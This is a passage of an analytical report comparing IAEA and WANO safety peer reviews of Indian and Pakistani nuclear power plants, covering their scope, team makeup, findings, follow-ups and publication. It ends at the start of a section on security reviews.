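Pakistan had only two power reactors to choose from in January 2004. Karachi 1 had already hosted OSART teams in 1985 and 1989. Chashma 1, a 300-megawatt pressurised water reactor of Chinese design, had been connected to the grid since June 2000 and had never hosted one. PAEC was also planning a similar unit on the same site, so advice on running Chashma 1 could help with the new unit.

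India had a wider choice in 2012. It picked Rajasthan 3 and 4, two 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors that had entered commercial service in June and December 2000. The site then had five operating reactors and two under construction, but the mission covered only units 3 and 4. Neither government has published its reasons. The four reactors at Kaiga are the same model, so India's choice, whether or not anyone intended it, meant that NPCIL could apply much of the IAEA's advice there without admitting an IAEA team.

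WANO eventually sends a team to every station, so the operator has less choice, but it can still decide how much each team reviews. In 2015 Pakistan hosted an OSART mission at Chashma 1 and a WANO review at neighbouring Chashma 2. In 2018 it had WANO review all four Chashma units together. A single visit disturbs the staff only once and shows how the units affect each other, but it leaves less time for each reactor.

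### Agreeing the scope

The IAEA's team leader and deputy visit the plant for a three-day preparatory meeting 12 to 18 months before the mission. They explain the method, train the staff in it and settle the final scope with the plant's managers.

The 2022 guidelines list 14 review areas. Ten apply at every plant: leadership and management, training, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from operating experience, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency preparedness, and accident management (dealing with severe damage to the reactor). The other four, which depend on the plant's stage of life or its methods, are long-term operation, commissioning, the transition to decommissioning, and the use of accident probability estimates.

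The list of review areas was shorter when Chashma 1 hosted its mission in 2004. That team covered the eight areas in the IAEA's *OSART guidelines* (1992) and also examined at greater length how the plant learned from events, using a newly written set of questions. By 2012, learning from events and accident management were both full areas, and the Rajasthan team reviewed all ten. The Rajasthan review took place about 20 months after the Fukushima accident, which led the IAEA to give more weight to accident management and safety culture.

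The host can ask for changes to the scope. A wide scope gives a fuller picture, because weak maintenance, for example, may result from poor training. A narrow scope takes less staff time and suits a plant that already knows where its problems are. WANO's visit to Chashma 1 from 12 to 16 March 2018 had a narrow scope, covering only organisation and administration, human performance, operation and equipment reliability.

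An OSART does not review security, except where a security measure might harm safety or a safety measure might harm security. None of its 14 review areas covers weapons work, so the government does not have to argue for keeping that off the agenda either.

### Settling the team

The IAEA recruits the experts after the preparatory meeting, three to nine months before the mission. The leader and deputy are always IAEA staff. Up to 16 outside reviewers and up to three observers join them. Each reviewer has at least ten years in the nuclear field and five as a supervisor or manager. No reviewer may come from the host country or have a conflict of interest.

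Under the guidelines, the host has no part in picking reviewers. But it must clear each one for site access, and a government that also issues the visas could presumably keep out someone it did not want.

The IAEA's reports on Chashma in 2004, Rajasthan in 2012 and Chashma in 2015 cover the three most recent OSART missions to India and Pakistan.

| | Chashma 1, 2004 | Rajasthan 3–4, 2012 | Chashma 1, 2015 |
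|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the programme | 122nd | 171st | 187th |
| Dates | 12–29 January | 29 October–15 November | 23 November–10 December |
| Review areas | 8, plus learning from events | 10 | 10 |
| Experts' countries | Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, France, Germany, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden | Belgium, Canada, Finland, Germany, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden | Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Romania, Russia, Ukraine |
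| Observer | One, from China | None listed | None listed |
| Combined experience | Over 300 years | About 350 years | About 270 years |

The reports list the reviewers' countries but not the number of reviewers. The IAEA now assigns one reviewer to each area and two to operations. If it staffed the earlier missions the same way, each team had about 13 people, including IAEA officials, with an average of 20 to 27 years in the industry. Canada, which had cut off nuclear supplies to India and Pakistan in the 1970s, provided experts for the 2004 and 2012 missions.

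Observers mostly come from plants that expect to host a mission. They help with the review and take home practices that would suit their own plant. A host can send staff to observe a mission elsewhere before its own begins. The Chinese observer at Chashma 1 had therefore come to learn, although China designed the reactor.

By 2015, China had a reviewer on the team, and none of the eight countries that sent experts in 2004 was represented. The IAEA's report does not explain the change. Part of it is routine, since experts change for every mission, according to IAEA (2023), but that does not account for a completely different set of countries. The reactor type does not explain it either, because Chashma 1 was the same pressurised water reactor both times, and each team included a country whose own plants were all heavy-water reactors (Canada in 2004 and Romania in 2015).

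The record does not show whether Western operators declined, Pakistan preferred other visitors, or the IAEA took whoever was available. Experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia served on the IAEA's nuclear security mission to Pakistan in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026). Three of those four countries were also on the 2015 team. This weakly suggests that the 2015 team's makeup was no accident, but two small teams with different jobs are too little evidence of a policy.

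One reviewer in 2015 was Chinese, and Chinese companies had designed and supplied the reactor. The report does not name the reviewer's employer, so it is unclear whether the reviewer worked for one of those companies. Today's rules exclude people with a conflict of interest, but not everyone from a supplier's country.

### Sending documents ahead

At least a month before the visit, the plant sends the team an advance information package in English. It describes the site and its main buildings, the safety systems, the organisation, recent performance and the plant's procedures in each review area. The IAEA advises hosts to compile it from existing documents, and many plants later use it to train new employees.

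The technical support section of the advance package includes an overview of the reactor's physics and how the plant manages fresh and used fuel. WANO teams also work from an advance package, and anything it said about fuel would be more sensitive at Kaiga than at Rajasthan 3 and 4, which are under safeguards. The host writes both packages and decides how much detail to give beyond what a safety reviewer needs.

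The package can also include the plant's own assessment of its shortcomings. Under the 2022 guidelines, a host may present a gap as a "self-identified issue", with supporting facts, an analysis of the causes and a plan to fix it. If the team agrees that the issue is real and the plan reasonable, the report records it under that name. The plant gets credit for honesty and a head start on the repairs, but it also puts in writing weaknesses that the visitors might never have noticed.

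The host then appoints a counterpart for each reviewer, often a senior manager in the same field, who should be free for the whole visit. It also appoints a "host plant peer", another senior member of staff, who acts as the link between the plant and the team and attends the team's own meetings. At Chashma 1 in 2004, the IAEA listed the host plant peer as part of the team.

The plant's peer can help both sides by correcting misunderstandings before they get into a finding. The plant also learns each evening what the reviewers suspect, which would be useful to a manager who wanted to hide something. But without the peer's help, the team would lose a good deal of time.

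### Eighteen days on site

The three missions in the table each lasted 18 days by the dates in their reports, as did WANO's review of Karachi 1, from 4 to 21 December 2017. IAEA (2012) gives 14 November as the last day at Rajasthan, a day earlier than the mission report does. The 18th day of the Chashma mission was for a meeting in the capital, and something similar may explain the difference at Rajasthan.

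The Chashma team arrived on Friday 9 January 2004 and trained over the weekend. On Monday it held an entrance meeting with the host and then began work. Before an OSART starts, the plant also trains the reviewers in the rules for entering the site. It may measure the radioactivity already in their bodies as a baseline for checking whether they pick up any more.

A typical schedule today begins with an entrance meeting and a tour of the plant, in several groups, to cover as much of it as possible. Nine full working days of review follow over two weeks. Reviewers collect evidence in three ways:

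- They read procedures, event reports and records, looking for differences between what the plant intends and what it does.
- They interview staff and contractors, in conversations that the guidelines say should not be interrogations.
- They watch people at work, which takes priority over the other two. They might follow a maintenance crew to see whether it uses the written procedure, or watch a shift hand over.

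Reviewers also examine performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. When an indicator changes, they have to find out why. Crews at a plant with few unplanned shutdowns can still skip steps in a procedure, so reviewers need to spend time on the plant floor as well.

Late each afternoon the reviewers go over the day's facts with their counterparts and agree the next day's work. They then write up their notes and meet as a team from five to six o'clock.

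The host can partly control what reviewers see, by letting ordinary work go ahead, including awkward jobs, or by postponing anything likely to go badly until they have left. Under the IAEA's code of conduct, reviewers should insist on a normal schedule, and they may turn up on night shifts and at weekends. WANO reviewers ask their counterparts whether what they saw was typical. These practices make it harder to stage a visit for 18 days, though a station with more than a year's notice will have tidied up to some extent beforehand.

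The 2004 team at Chashma also reviewed the plant's safety culture, meaning the attitudes that determine whether people put safety first when it is inconvenient. After training in the subject, the experts discussed their observations at each daily meeting. They drew on interviews with staff from senior managers to field workers. At the end, each member filled in a questionnaire ranking the plant's main strengths and weaknesses, and the team then agreed on a joint view. The IAEA's deputy team leader coordinated the work.

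This procedure leaves little time to examine how a reactor uses its fuel. The technical support reviewer covers fuel as well as testing, design changes, ageing equipment, protection against fire and flood, and safety computers. With nine days for all of that, the reviewer is unlikely to notice if operators had removed fuel early from a few channels.

### Drafting the findings and the exit meeting

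Reviewers write each finding by grouping facts from their notes that point to the same weakness, describing the underlying problem in one sentence and adding its likely effect on safety. At least one fact should come from how people or equipment performed, so that a finding does not rest only on a flaw in a document. Each finding must also cite the IAEA standard that the plant falls short of.

If the gap is serious enough, the team makes a recommendation, worded as what the plant "should" achieve. Otherwise it makes a suggestion, worded as what the plant "should consider". In both cases the plant decides how to do it. At Rajasthan, for instance, the team wanted better inspection of fire doors and left the method to the station. WANO reviewers instead write up an "area for improvement", also after checking the facts with the plant.

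A host that disagrees with a finding does best to present new facts early. Reviewers tell their counterparts about each problem as it develops, and the last two days are for agreeing on the final wording. Reviewers should listen to objections but not back down when a counterpart is merely being defensive. The plant's manager receives the resulting technical notes before the exit meeting, and normally only the host and the IAEA may see them.

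The reviewers then present their results to the plant's managers, the regulator and any other organisations involved. At the same meeting, the host and the team leader agree on when a smaller team will return. The host can also ask for a press release or hold a press conference, which makes the review public before the full report is finished.

On the day India's review finished, the IAEA issued a public statement listing several good practices and several weaknesses at Rajasthan. It also reported that the plant had asked for a return visit in about 15 months. The plant and AERB could still comment on factual points, and the government was to receive the final report within three months.

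In 2004 the team presented its findings at Chashma on Wednesday 28 January, with representatives of PAEC and PNRA present. The next day it presented them again in Islamabad to the chairmen of both bodies and to Taniguchi, the IAEA's deputy director general for safety. Going to the capital takes another day and puts plant managers in an awkward position in front of their superiors, but the people who control money and staff hear the criticism directly from the foreign experts. PAEC's chairman was also responsible for the weapons reactors at Khushab, so much of what he oversaw was closed to the team advising him.

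Chashma's managers said in 2004 and again in 2015 that they would accept a return visit in about 18 months. The follow-up to the 2015 mission took place two years later, from 11 to 15 December 2017. Another international team, from WANO, was at work at Karachi 1 that week.

### The WANO reviews

The dates below come mainly from the Government of India's 2022 report and the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *National Report for Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2022). Many Indian reviews are missing because India's report gives dates for only some of them.

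| Date | Where | Kind of WANO visit |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | Karachi 1 | Peer review |
| 1998 | An Indian station | India's first peer review |
| January 2000 (planned) | Narora 1–2 | Peer review |
| 2006 | An Indian plant under construction | India's first pre-startup review |
| 2015, follow-up 2017 | NPCIL headquarters | Corporate review |
| 2015, follow-up March 2017 | Chashma 2 | Peer review |
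| December 2017 | Karachi 1 | Peer review |
| March 2018 | Chashma 1 | Visit on selected subjects |
| August–September 2018, follow-up February 2021 | Chashma 1–4 | Review of the whole site |
| 2019 | Rajasthan 2, Rajasthan 3–4 | Peer reviews |
| 2022 | Kakrapar 1–2 | Peer review |

The Narora entry relies on a newspaper notice, Business Line's *WANO to review Narora plant* (1999), which announced the review for the following month, when Narora was still outside IAEA safeguards. India's 2022 report only implies that WANO reviewers worked at a station closed to IAEA inspectors. If the Narora review took place, it is an example of this with a known date.

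A pre-startup review normally takes place a month or two before staff load the first fuel. By then they have usually run the plant hot without fuel, so reviewers can assess systems in operation while there is still time to fix problems. NPCIL was the first member of WANO's Tokyo centre to invite such a team, and had hosted pre-startup reviews at six plants by 2022.

WANO requires its members to host these reviews for each new unit, so Karachi 2 and 3 should have had them before entering commercial service in May 2021 and April 2022. Pakistan's 2022 account of its international reviews lists none at either reactor. The account is a summary and may have left them out, but no public source confirms that they took place.

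India's corporate review in 2015 examined NPCIL's head office, which was easy to open to reviewers because NPCIL does no weapons work. Pakistan's account lists no corporate review of PAEC, whose power business would have to be separated from its weapons work before it could admit one.

The pandemic stopped WANO's peer reviews in India in 2020 and 2021. Pakistan's report lists the follow-up at Chashma from 15 to 26 February 2021 but does not specify whether the team travelled or worked remotely. India's report and Pakistan's both date from August 2022, and outsiders usually learn of a WANO visit only when the host mentions it. No later WANO review of a plant in either country has been confirmed.

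By 2022 NPCIL had also provided about 65 reviewers to WANO and put more than 200 engineers through its standard training for peer reviewers. Lending staff leaves a station without some of its experienced people for several weeks, but they see how another plant handles the same job. Pakistan's account of its reviews includes no comparable figure for PAEC.

### Whether Indians and Pakistanis have reviewed each other's plants

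There is no public evidence that Indians and Pakistanis have reviewed each other's reactors. No Indian served on the OSART teams at Chashma 1 in 2004 and 2015, and no Pakistani served on the one at Rajasthan in 2012. In their reports, India does not say where its 65 WANO reviewers went, and neither country gives the nationalities of the WANO reviewers it admitted, so an exchange through WANO is possible.

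NPCIL's visits to foreign plants follow the same pattern. Its engineers have been to stations in South Korea, Argentina, China, Ukraine, Romania, Russia, Canada and the United States, among others. Pakistan is not on the list, although for decades Karachi 1 was one of the foreign reactors closest in design to India's early heavy-water reactors.

The two operators share information without meeting at each other's plants. NPCIL sent WANO 55 reports on events at its stations in 2020 and 54 in 2021, so that other operators could learn from them. It also exchanges reports through the CANDU Owners Group, which Karachi 1 joined in 1989. An engineer in Karachi could have read about a fault at Rajasthan and checked for it at their own plant.

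## Publishing the findings and acting on them

A review team gives its host a written list of weaknesses. The host chooses what to publish and what to fix, and India and Pakistan have made different choices.

### What the public can read

The IAEA makes an OSART report public 90 days after sending it to the host government, unless the government has asked in writing to keep it restricted.

The IAEA has posted only the introduction and main conclusions of its OSART reports on Chashma 1 (2004 and 2015) and Rajasthan 3 and 4 (2012). Each posted version is a few pages long and leaves out the detailed findings for each review area. That doesn't prove that either government objected, since the IAEA may have chosen to post a summary. But a government can also publish the whole report itself, as France does for its plants, and neither India nor Pakistan appears to have done so. Security reviews are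 kept more private. The IAEA's list of missions for August to October 2017 has downloads for the OSART and IRRS missions but none for the security missions to Germany and China.

Indians learned more about Rajasthan from parliament, where members questioned the government at least three times. The first answer, in Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Stations* (2012), came on 5 December 2012, three weeks after the team left. A year later the minister listed the subjects of the findings (Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (2013)). His successor gave more detail in Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (2014), counting 13 good practices, seven recommendations and seven suggestions and describing most of them in a line each. The IAEA's summary gives only the five proposals that the team thought most significant. But the 2014 list omits one of those five, the emergency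 control centre, which the 2013 list had included.

Reviews of a regulator are easier to publish because they cover laws, staffing and inspection methods. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Pakistan* (2022) is public in full, including the reviewers' names and an appendix of the findings that were still open.

WANO's confidentiality evidently does not stop a host from summarising its own results. In its national report for the CNS meeting of 2023, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) set out what WANO's team had found at Karachi 1 in December 2017. The team praised a new computer system for displaying and recording plant data, better control of radioactive contamination, and fire protection on the trays that carry cables to the safety systems. It also named three areas for improvement:

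- In a few tests of the emergency diesel generators, staff had not followed important steps in the procedure. The plant also had gaps in the way it protected equipment during operation and maintenance.
- The plant's systems for planning work, analysing faults and correcting them had often failed to cure long-standing equipment problems or to prevent significant events.
- Leaders had not set high enough standards or insisted on them.

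The first finding is more serious than it may sound, because the diesels supply the cooling pumps when the grid fails, and Karachi's grid was small and unstable. The team also rated the plant on ten traits of a good safety culture. It rated continuous learning highest, leaders' accountability second lowest, and the way staff carried out their work lowest.

PNRA gave less detail about some of the reactors that still run. For Chashma 2, it reported that WANO's follow-up team had found progress satisfactory or on track in the areas for improvement identified in 2015, but it did not name those areas. PAEC had permanently closed Karachi 1 by the time the national report came out in August 2022, so PNRA risked little by being frank about that plant's managers.

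India's report for the same meeting has a section on WANO reviews that gives numbers and dates but no findings, so other governments don't learn what the reviewers thought of the plants' managers. India does tell them about faults. The same report describes five significant events at Indian plants, including cracks in the coolant pipes of Tarapur 1 and 2 and a hydrogen fire in the basement of the stack there.

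A host's summary of review findings gives the host's own view of them. PNRA and the operator, PAEC, wrote Pakistan's report together. They call the safety record of the country's plants "excellent" and add that international peer reviews confirm this. Yet WANO's team had warned that the weak processes at Karachi 1 could leave it open to further significant events. That warning doesn't rule out a good past record, but it is a stretch to count the review as an endorsement.

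Newer accounts should exist by now. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety had to file national reports by 1 September 2025 for a meeting in April 2026, and to describe how they had responded to peer review missions, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). India sent 15 delegates to that meeting (Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, *India Participates in the 10th Review Meeting*, 2026).

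### What the teams found at Rajasthan and Chashma

The IAEA team's first proposal for Rajasthan 3 and 4 was that the station inspect and maintain its fire doors well enough to catch any that didn't close properly. A reactor has duplicate safety systems in separate rooms so that one fire cannot destroy both, but a faulty door could let a fire spread from one room to the other. The team also asked for more work to keep electrical cables in good condition. India had reason to take both points seriously, because in the Narora accident of 1993 the fire had spread along cables.

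The team's third proposal was to improve the testing of standby equipment. A backup pump may sit idle for months, and a fault in it can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. The fourth was to analyse the root causes of events more thoroughly, so that staff would learn all they could from them. The fifth was to upgrade the emergency control centre so that staff could stay in it after an accident and monitor conditions continuously.

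These are faults in existing programmes, and the team also found much to praise. Maintenance crews practised on full-size mock-ups before entering high-radiation areas. Since Fukushima the station had added backup connections for cooling water, and its operators regularly rehearsed using them. The smaller suggestions that the minister listed in 2014 included better ways to spot defects on the plant floor and an evaluation of the station's measures against severe accidents.

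At Chashma 1 in 2004, the IAEA team was more worried about management. It advised managers to delegate and control work properly, write a strategic plan, set and enforce high standards, secure strong technical support, and write and revise procedures faster. It also wanted an effective system for learning from events. In a separate review of safety culture, the team praised the engineers' openness but found that the plant accepted low standards, that managers spent too little time on the plant floor, and that staff did not always follow procedures, including those for radiation protection. The team thought these problems were partly due to the plant's isolation from the rest of the nuclear industry.

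Eleven years later another IAEA team made three main proposals at the same reactor. Managers should communicate clear expectations and correct unsafe behaviour when they saw it. The plant should monitor and analyse the reliability of its emergency diesel generators more systematically. It should also improve how it reviewed and validated its procedures. Like the first team, this one found strengths, such as a shift schedule that left enough time for training and the re-creation of events from the plant's logbooks on the training simulator.

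There is little evidence that Rajasthan was the better-run station in these years. Different teams reviewed the two plants, which are of different types, and the public summaries show only what each team put first. In its report on Pakistan's regulator, the IAEA warns readers not to compare the number of findings between countries, and the same caution makes sense for power stations.

### Which weaknesses came back

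Comparing reviews of one operator over time is safer. The table covers PAEC's two stations and uses the OSART teams' headline findings and PNRA's summaries of WANO's findings. A dash means the subject was not among those findings, though the team may have raised it elsewhere.

| Weakness | Chashma 1, 2004 | Chashma 1, 2015 | Chashma 1, 2017–18 | Karachi 1, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' standards | Set and enforce high standards | Make expectations clear, correct unsafe behaviour | – | Leaders' standards too low |
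| Procedures | Write and revise them faster | Review and validate them better | – | Staff skipped steps in some diesel tests |
| Learning from events | Put an effective system in place | – | Insufficient progress (2017); better correction of faults needed (2018) | Correction of faults often ineffective |
| Emergency diesels | – | Track their reliability | – | Follow the test procedure |

Learning from events is the longest-running issue. In 2004 the team doubted that Chashma 1 had a working system for it. The 2015 mission must have raised the subject again, because the follow-up team of December 2017 judged that the plant had made too little progress in using operating experience. The plant then revised its process for correcting faults, set up a mixed group of specialists to screen reported problems daily, and made the committee that approves corrective action meet every day. Three months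 later WANO's team still recommended a better process. In response, Chashma had a group of managers, chaired by the plant manager, review the reports daily. It also added codes to its records so that staff could pick out near misses or human errors, and planned a check on the quality of its root-cause analyses.

On one reading, the plant had not solved the problem in 14 years, but the complaints also changed. The first team asked for an effective system. By 2018 the concerns were how well managers used the system and how good the analysis was, which are the problems of a plant that has made progress. The findings on procedures also shifted, from writing them to validating them.

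A repeated finding is also weaker evidence than it looks. Review teams look for room for improvement, and managers at almost any plant could set clearer standards. The IAEA raised its own standards between 2004 and 2015, especially after Fukushima, so a plant could improve and still fall short. The finding about the diesels is harder to excuse, because two teams from different organisations criticised the same kind of safety equipment at two PAEC plants within about two years. Chashma had trouble analysing reliability and Karachi had trouble carrying out tests, but a head office that read both findings together should have wanted to look at the diesels at its other plants.

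No public document mentions a return visit after the 2004 mission. If none took place, the plant went eleven years between OSART missions without anyone from the IAEA checking what it had done.

### What the return visits showed

A follow-up team grades what the plant has done about each original finding. OSART teams use "resolved", "satisfactory progress" and "insufficient progress". IAEA (2014), announcing a follow-up in Bulgaria, described such visits as a standard part of the programme, usually within two years. According to NS Energy, the team there graded every finding either "resolved" or "satisfactory progress".

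| First review | Return visit | Time between | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi 1, ageing, November 1999 | February 2007 | 7 years | Of 17 issues, 5 solved, 10 partly solved, 2 in progress |
| Rajasthan 3–4, OSART, 2012 | February 2014 | 15 months | "Significant progress" |
| Pakistan's regulator, IRRS, 2014 | February–March 2022 | nearly 8 years | All 13 recommendations and 29 of 31 suggestions closed |
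| Chashma 1, OSART, 2015 | December 2017 | 2 years | 97 per cent addressed or being addressed, one issue with insufficient progress |

Chashma's 97 per cent looks better than it is, because it combines repairs that the plant had finished with others that it had only begun satisfactorily. PNRA does not say how many fall into each group. If only one issue fell short, the total would have been between 29 and 39, at least twice the 14 at Rajasthan.

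India published no figure for Rajasthan, and its officials' second account of the result was slightly more favourable than the first. In July 2014 the minister told parliament that the corrective work had gone much further than the team intended "in some cases". That September, Sinha (2014) told the IAEA's members in *Chairman AEC's Statement at 58th IAEA General Conference* that it had done so "in many cases". Neither man reported whether any finding remained unresolved. The claim is plausible, since the station had more than a year to prepare for a known list of 14 items. It would be easy to confirm if the government released the team's grades.

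The ageing reviews at Karachi 1 are the most detailed and the least flattering. Old reactors suffer from corroded pipes, brittle cable insulation and parts that nobody makes any more, and a plant is supposed to have a programme to track each kind of problem. An IAEA team reviewed Karachi 1's programmes in November 1999. When the IAEA returned in February 2007, the plant had fully solved only five of the 17 issues. The team rewrote the rest as nine recommendations and two suggestions, then added 22 recommendations on newer programmes for pumps, cables, concrete and other parts. The plant therefore ended the follow-up with a longer list than it had started with. However, it had by then written a station instruction and technical manuals on ageing, and the team praised its managers for their leadership.

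Four IAEA experts returned to Karachi 1 in October 2018, when the reactor was 16 years past its design life. The IAEA listed nine issues this time. The plant had not fully identified which parts needed monitoring, and its ageing programmes for mechanical parts were incomplete. It also had no systematic programme for ageing cables, even though the IAEA had sent specialists in November 2000 to advise on the ageing of its instrument cables.

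The experts did not check what the plant had done about the 2007 recommendations, so these documents don't show how many of the nine issues were old. They found progress overall and advised the plant to set priorities according to how long the reactor still had to run. The advice was sensible, since PAEC closed the reactor less than three years later. PNRA's 2022 report, a year after the closure, still describes the plant as restructuring its ageing programme in response to the experts' visit, probably because the sentence was carried over from an earlier edition.

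### Why an adviser's finding needs a regulator

An OSART team can recommend a change and come back once to see whether the plant has made it. If managers later drop the change because it costs too much, the IAEA will not know unless the government invites another team. A WANO team has more influence over its host because another WANO team will follow it, but the regulator may never learn what either team found.

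A national regulator remains after the IAEA's experts leave. It can make a repair a condition of the licence, send inspectors to check the work, and keep the reactor shut until they are satisfied. Karachi 1's permission to run lasted until 30 September 2018, and the IAEA's experts arrived the next day. PNRA, Pakistan's regulator, extended the licence on condition that the reactor stayed shut down. For about eight months, staff tested the fuel channels, measured the thickness of the coolant pipes, overhauled pumps and examined the steam generator tubes. PNRA let the plant restart in May 2019. The IAEA could not have kept the reactor shut over the nine issues its experts raised. PNRA's account does not make clear whether it made the restart depend on any of them, and its summary of the work does not mention the cables.

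A regulator can also reach plants that no IAEA team has visited. India's AERB found that Madras lacked the air-handling unit that the standard design includes for the main control room, and told the station to install one, according to an undated press report in India Environment Portal's *AERB detects flaws at nuclear plants*. At Narora it found that a failed earthquake-shutdown circuit would go unnoticed until the next scheduled test. At Rajasthan 3 and 4, some radiation monitors ran on the ordinary power supply, which fails with the grid, instead of the battery-backed one. None of the OSART team's headline proposals at Rajasthan is as specific as these findings.

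All this depends on a regulator that is competent and willing to oppose the operator, and IRRS missions review the regulator. In Pakistan, the 2022 IRRS team closed 42 of the 44 findings from 2014, though by the IAEA's account PNRA's evidence included steps it had still to take as well as steps it had taken. The team's list of PNRA's achievements included new regulations, the regulation of three new power reactors from construction to start-up, a rebuilt emergency centre, and separate funds for decommissioning and radioactive waste. The team also thought that PNRA could do more to grade its inspection findings by their importance to safety. An inspector who treats a missing signature as seriously as a faulty diesel generator will wear out the operator's patience over minor problems.

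The regulator, PNRA, had also started to examine safety culture, where foreign teams kept finding weaknesses. It assessed Chashma 1 in 2019 and Karachi 1 in 2020, using the IAEA's method and its own inspectors' observations from plant visits, and passed the findings to the plants' managers to act on. PNRA reported that it had 344 professional staff and needed more.

The team also encouraged Pakistan to consider joining the international convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, and to invite a review of how it manages them (IAEA, 2022). The reviewers discussed the convention with the foreign ministry as well as with PNRA. The IAEA does not say why Pakistan has not joined. A state that makes plutonium for weapons may be more cautious about promises on spent fuel than on power stations.

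India's 2015 IRRS mission was more critical of the government. The IAEA called AERB experienced and knowledgeable but recommended that India put AERB's independence into law and separate it from bodies that could unduly influence its decisions. It also advised AERB to consider more frequent on-site inspections of power stations, and to write detailed procedures for its role in an emergency. AERB accepted the findings and began work on an action plan (World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes review of Indian regulator*).

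Progress since then has depended on whether AERB could act alone. It could send more inspectors on its own, and by the 2023 CNS meeting India's country group was crediting it with a stronger presence at the sites, according to the IAEA. In 2022 a follow-up team spent 12 days in India, looked at radiation sources in medicine and industry as well as power plants, and praised AERB's commitment and professionalism (World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Indian regulatory review*). But only Parliament could give AERB a statutory basis. Parliament was already debating a bill for a new regulator in 2012, but the bill lapsed, and AERB got its statutory basis only with the SHANTI Act, more than ten years after the IRRS team's recommendation.

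A regulator can make a power station act on an outside reviewer's findings, but no equivalent body can enforce findings about the government, so ministers follow that advice only when they want to.

### Can an invited team vouch for a fleet?

In November 2012, while the OSART team was still at work in Rajasthan, two Indian campaign groups, the People's Union for Civil Liberties and the Coalition for Nuclear Disarmament and Peace, held a press conference to say that the visit proved little. The Hindu's *IAEA team raised serious safety issues at Rawatbhata, say activists* reported their case. They objected mainly to the choice of reactors. The journalist Praful Bidwai noted that the IAEA was reviewing units 3 and 4, although leaks of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had exposed 34 casual workers at unit 5 that June. Kavita Srivastava of the People's Union said that the plant had told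 contract workers to stay away or work only at night until the team left. The groups expected the final report to stay secret. They wanted an independent review of the whole industry and a halt to new reactors until it was done.

The station's spokesman denied all the allegations. He said the team was working in an "absolutely independent" manner and would report to the IAEA, which would share the report with NPCIL. He also said that the government had invited the team and that this was not an inspection. He said the team's job was to look at the station's proven good practices and whether it followed safety standards.

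That reply is fair about the team but concedes most of the argument about the review. Nobody has shown that the experts lacked independence in judging what they saw. But the activists had asked who chose what the team would see, and it was the government. They were largely right about publication too, as the detailed findings have not come out. Other claims have less support. The activists had heard that the team was alarmed about missing auxiliary generators and outdated equipment for measuring workers' radiation doses, but neither appears among the team's main conclusions. The story about contract workers would be serious if true, because it would mean that the people with the least protection were kept away from the reviewers, but the newspaper offers no evidence for it beyond Srivastava's word.

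By 6 August 2014, Unit 5 had run for 765 days without stopping, which Sinha called the longest run anywhere in two decades. The run therefore began at the start of July 2012, within weeks of the leaks that exposed the workers. A long run shows that the equipment is reliable and that operators avoid mistakes that trip the reactor. It is little evidence of whether casual workers wear the right protection during a maintenance shutdown, which was the activists' complaint.

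After Fukushima, the Indian government decided to have IAEA OSART teams review the safety of Indian plants, but in December 2013 the minister told parliament that there was no proposal to send them to every station. He relied instead on AERB's regular reviews and on other international peer reviews, which in practice meant WANO's. An OSART review takes a year of preparation and three weeks of a station's time, which is a lot to repeat at every plant when India's plants are much alike. In 2014 the government added that NPCIL had made the changes recommended at Rajasthan in similar units elsewhere.

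Sharing the fixes from one station with the others is the best answer to the activists, because a weakness in the standard way of maintaining fire doors probably exists at every station that uses it. But the follow-up team checked only Rajasthan 3 and 4, so for Kaiga or Kakrapar the public has to trust NPCIL, or AERB if it checked. Sharing fixes also does nothing about faults that exist only at another station.

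### The leaks at Kakrapar

Kakrapar, in Gujarat, has two older heavy-water reactors of the same 220-megawatt size as Rajasthan 3 and 4. They were presumably among the similar units in which NPCIL had made the changes by July 2014. On 1 July 2015 a pressure tube in one of unit 2's roughly 300 fuel channels leaked. On 11 March 2016 a pressure tube in unit 1 failed and spilled coolant inside the reactor building. The reactor shut down automatically, and officials reported no rise in radiation outside the plant. NPCIL had to fit new tubes in both reactors, which came back into service only in 2018 and 2019.

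Investigators eventually traced the damage to corrosion on the outside of the tubes. Each tube sits inside a larger one, with carbon dioxide in the gap between them, and impurities in the gas had attacked the metal. An OSART or WANO team would have had little chance of seeing this, because the corrosion was in a sealed gap that the station's own routine inspections had not been designed to examine. Karachi 1's sagging fuel channel had gone unnoticed in much the same way in 1989.

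The leaks therefore do not show that the reviews failed at their own job, but they do count against the broader claim that a well-reviewed fleet is a safe one, which governments tend to make when they receive a good report. They also bear on the analysis of root causes, which the Rajasthan team had raised. More than eight months passed between the two leaks, and unit 1 was still running with tubes exposed to the same kind of gas. A defender of NPCIL can reply that the cause was unusual and took specialists far longer than eight months to establish, so a better system at the station might not have saved unit 1. The station probably could not have explained the first leak in time, but the public findings do not settle whether that leak was reason enough to examine unit 1's tubes sooner.

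No one can count the accidents that reviews prevented, because serious failures are rare and WANO reviews nearly every plant, so there is no similar group of unreviewed reactors for comparison. There is evidence of changed practice, such as the daily screening of faults at Chashma and the extra work that the follow-up team noted at Rajasthan. Those changes ought to reduce risk, but by how much is a matter of engineering judgement.

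Other governments then pressed India on the cause of the leaks. At the 2017 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), India received three challenges and one suggestion, and one of the four was to establish the root cause at Kakrapar. Its country group had closed all four by the 2023 meeting. The convention provides no power to impose fines or shut down plants, but a country must answer to the other members for each item at the next meeting.

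## Letting in reviewers of security

India and Pakistan had hosted foreign safety teams for decades before either let outsiders review nuclear security, meaning protection against theft, sabotage and attack. Pakistan admitted an IAEA security team for the first time in the autumn of 2026. India committed in 2016 to accepting such reviews, but there is no public record that it has hosted one.

### What a security team examines

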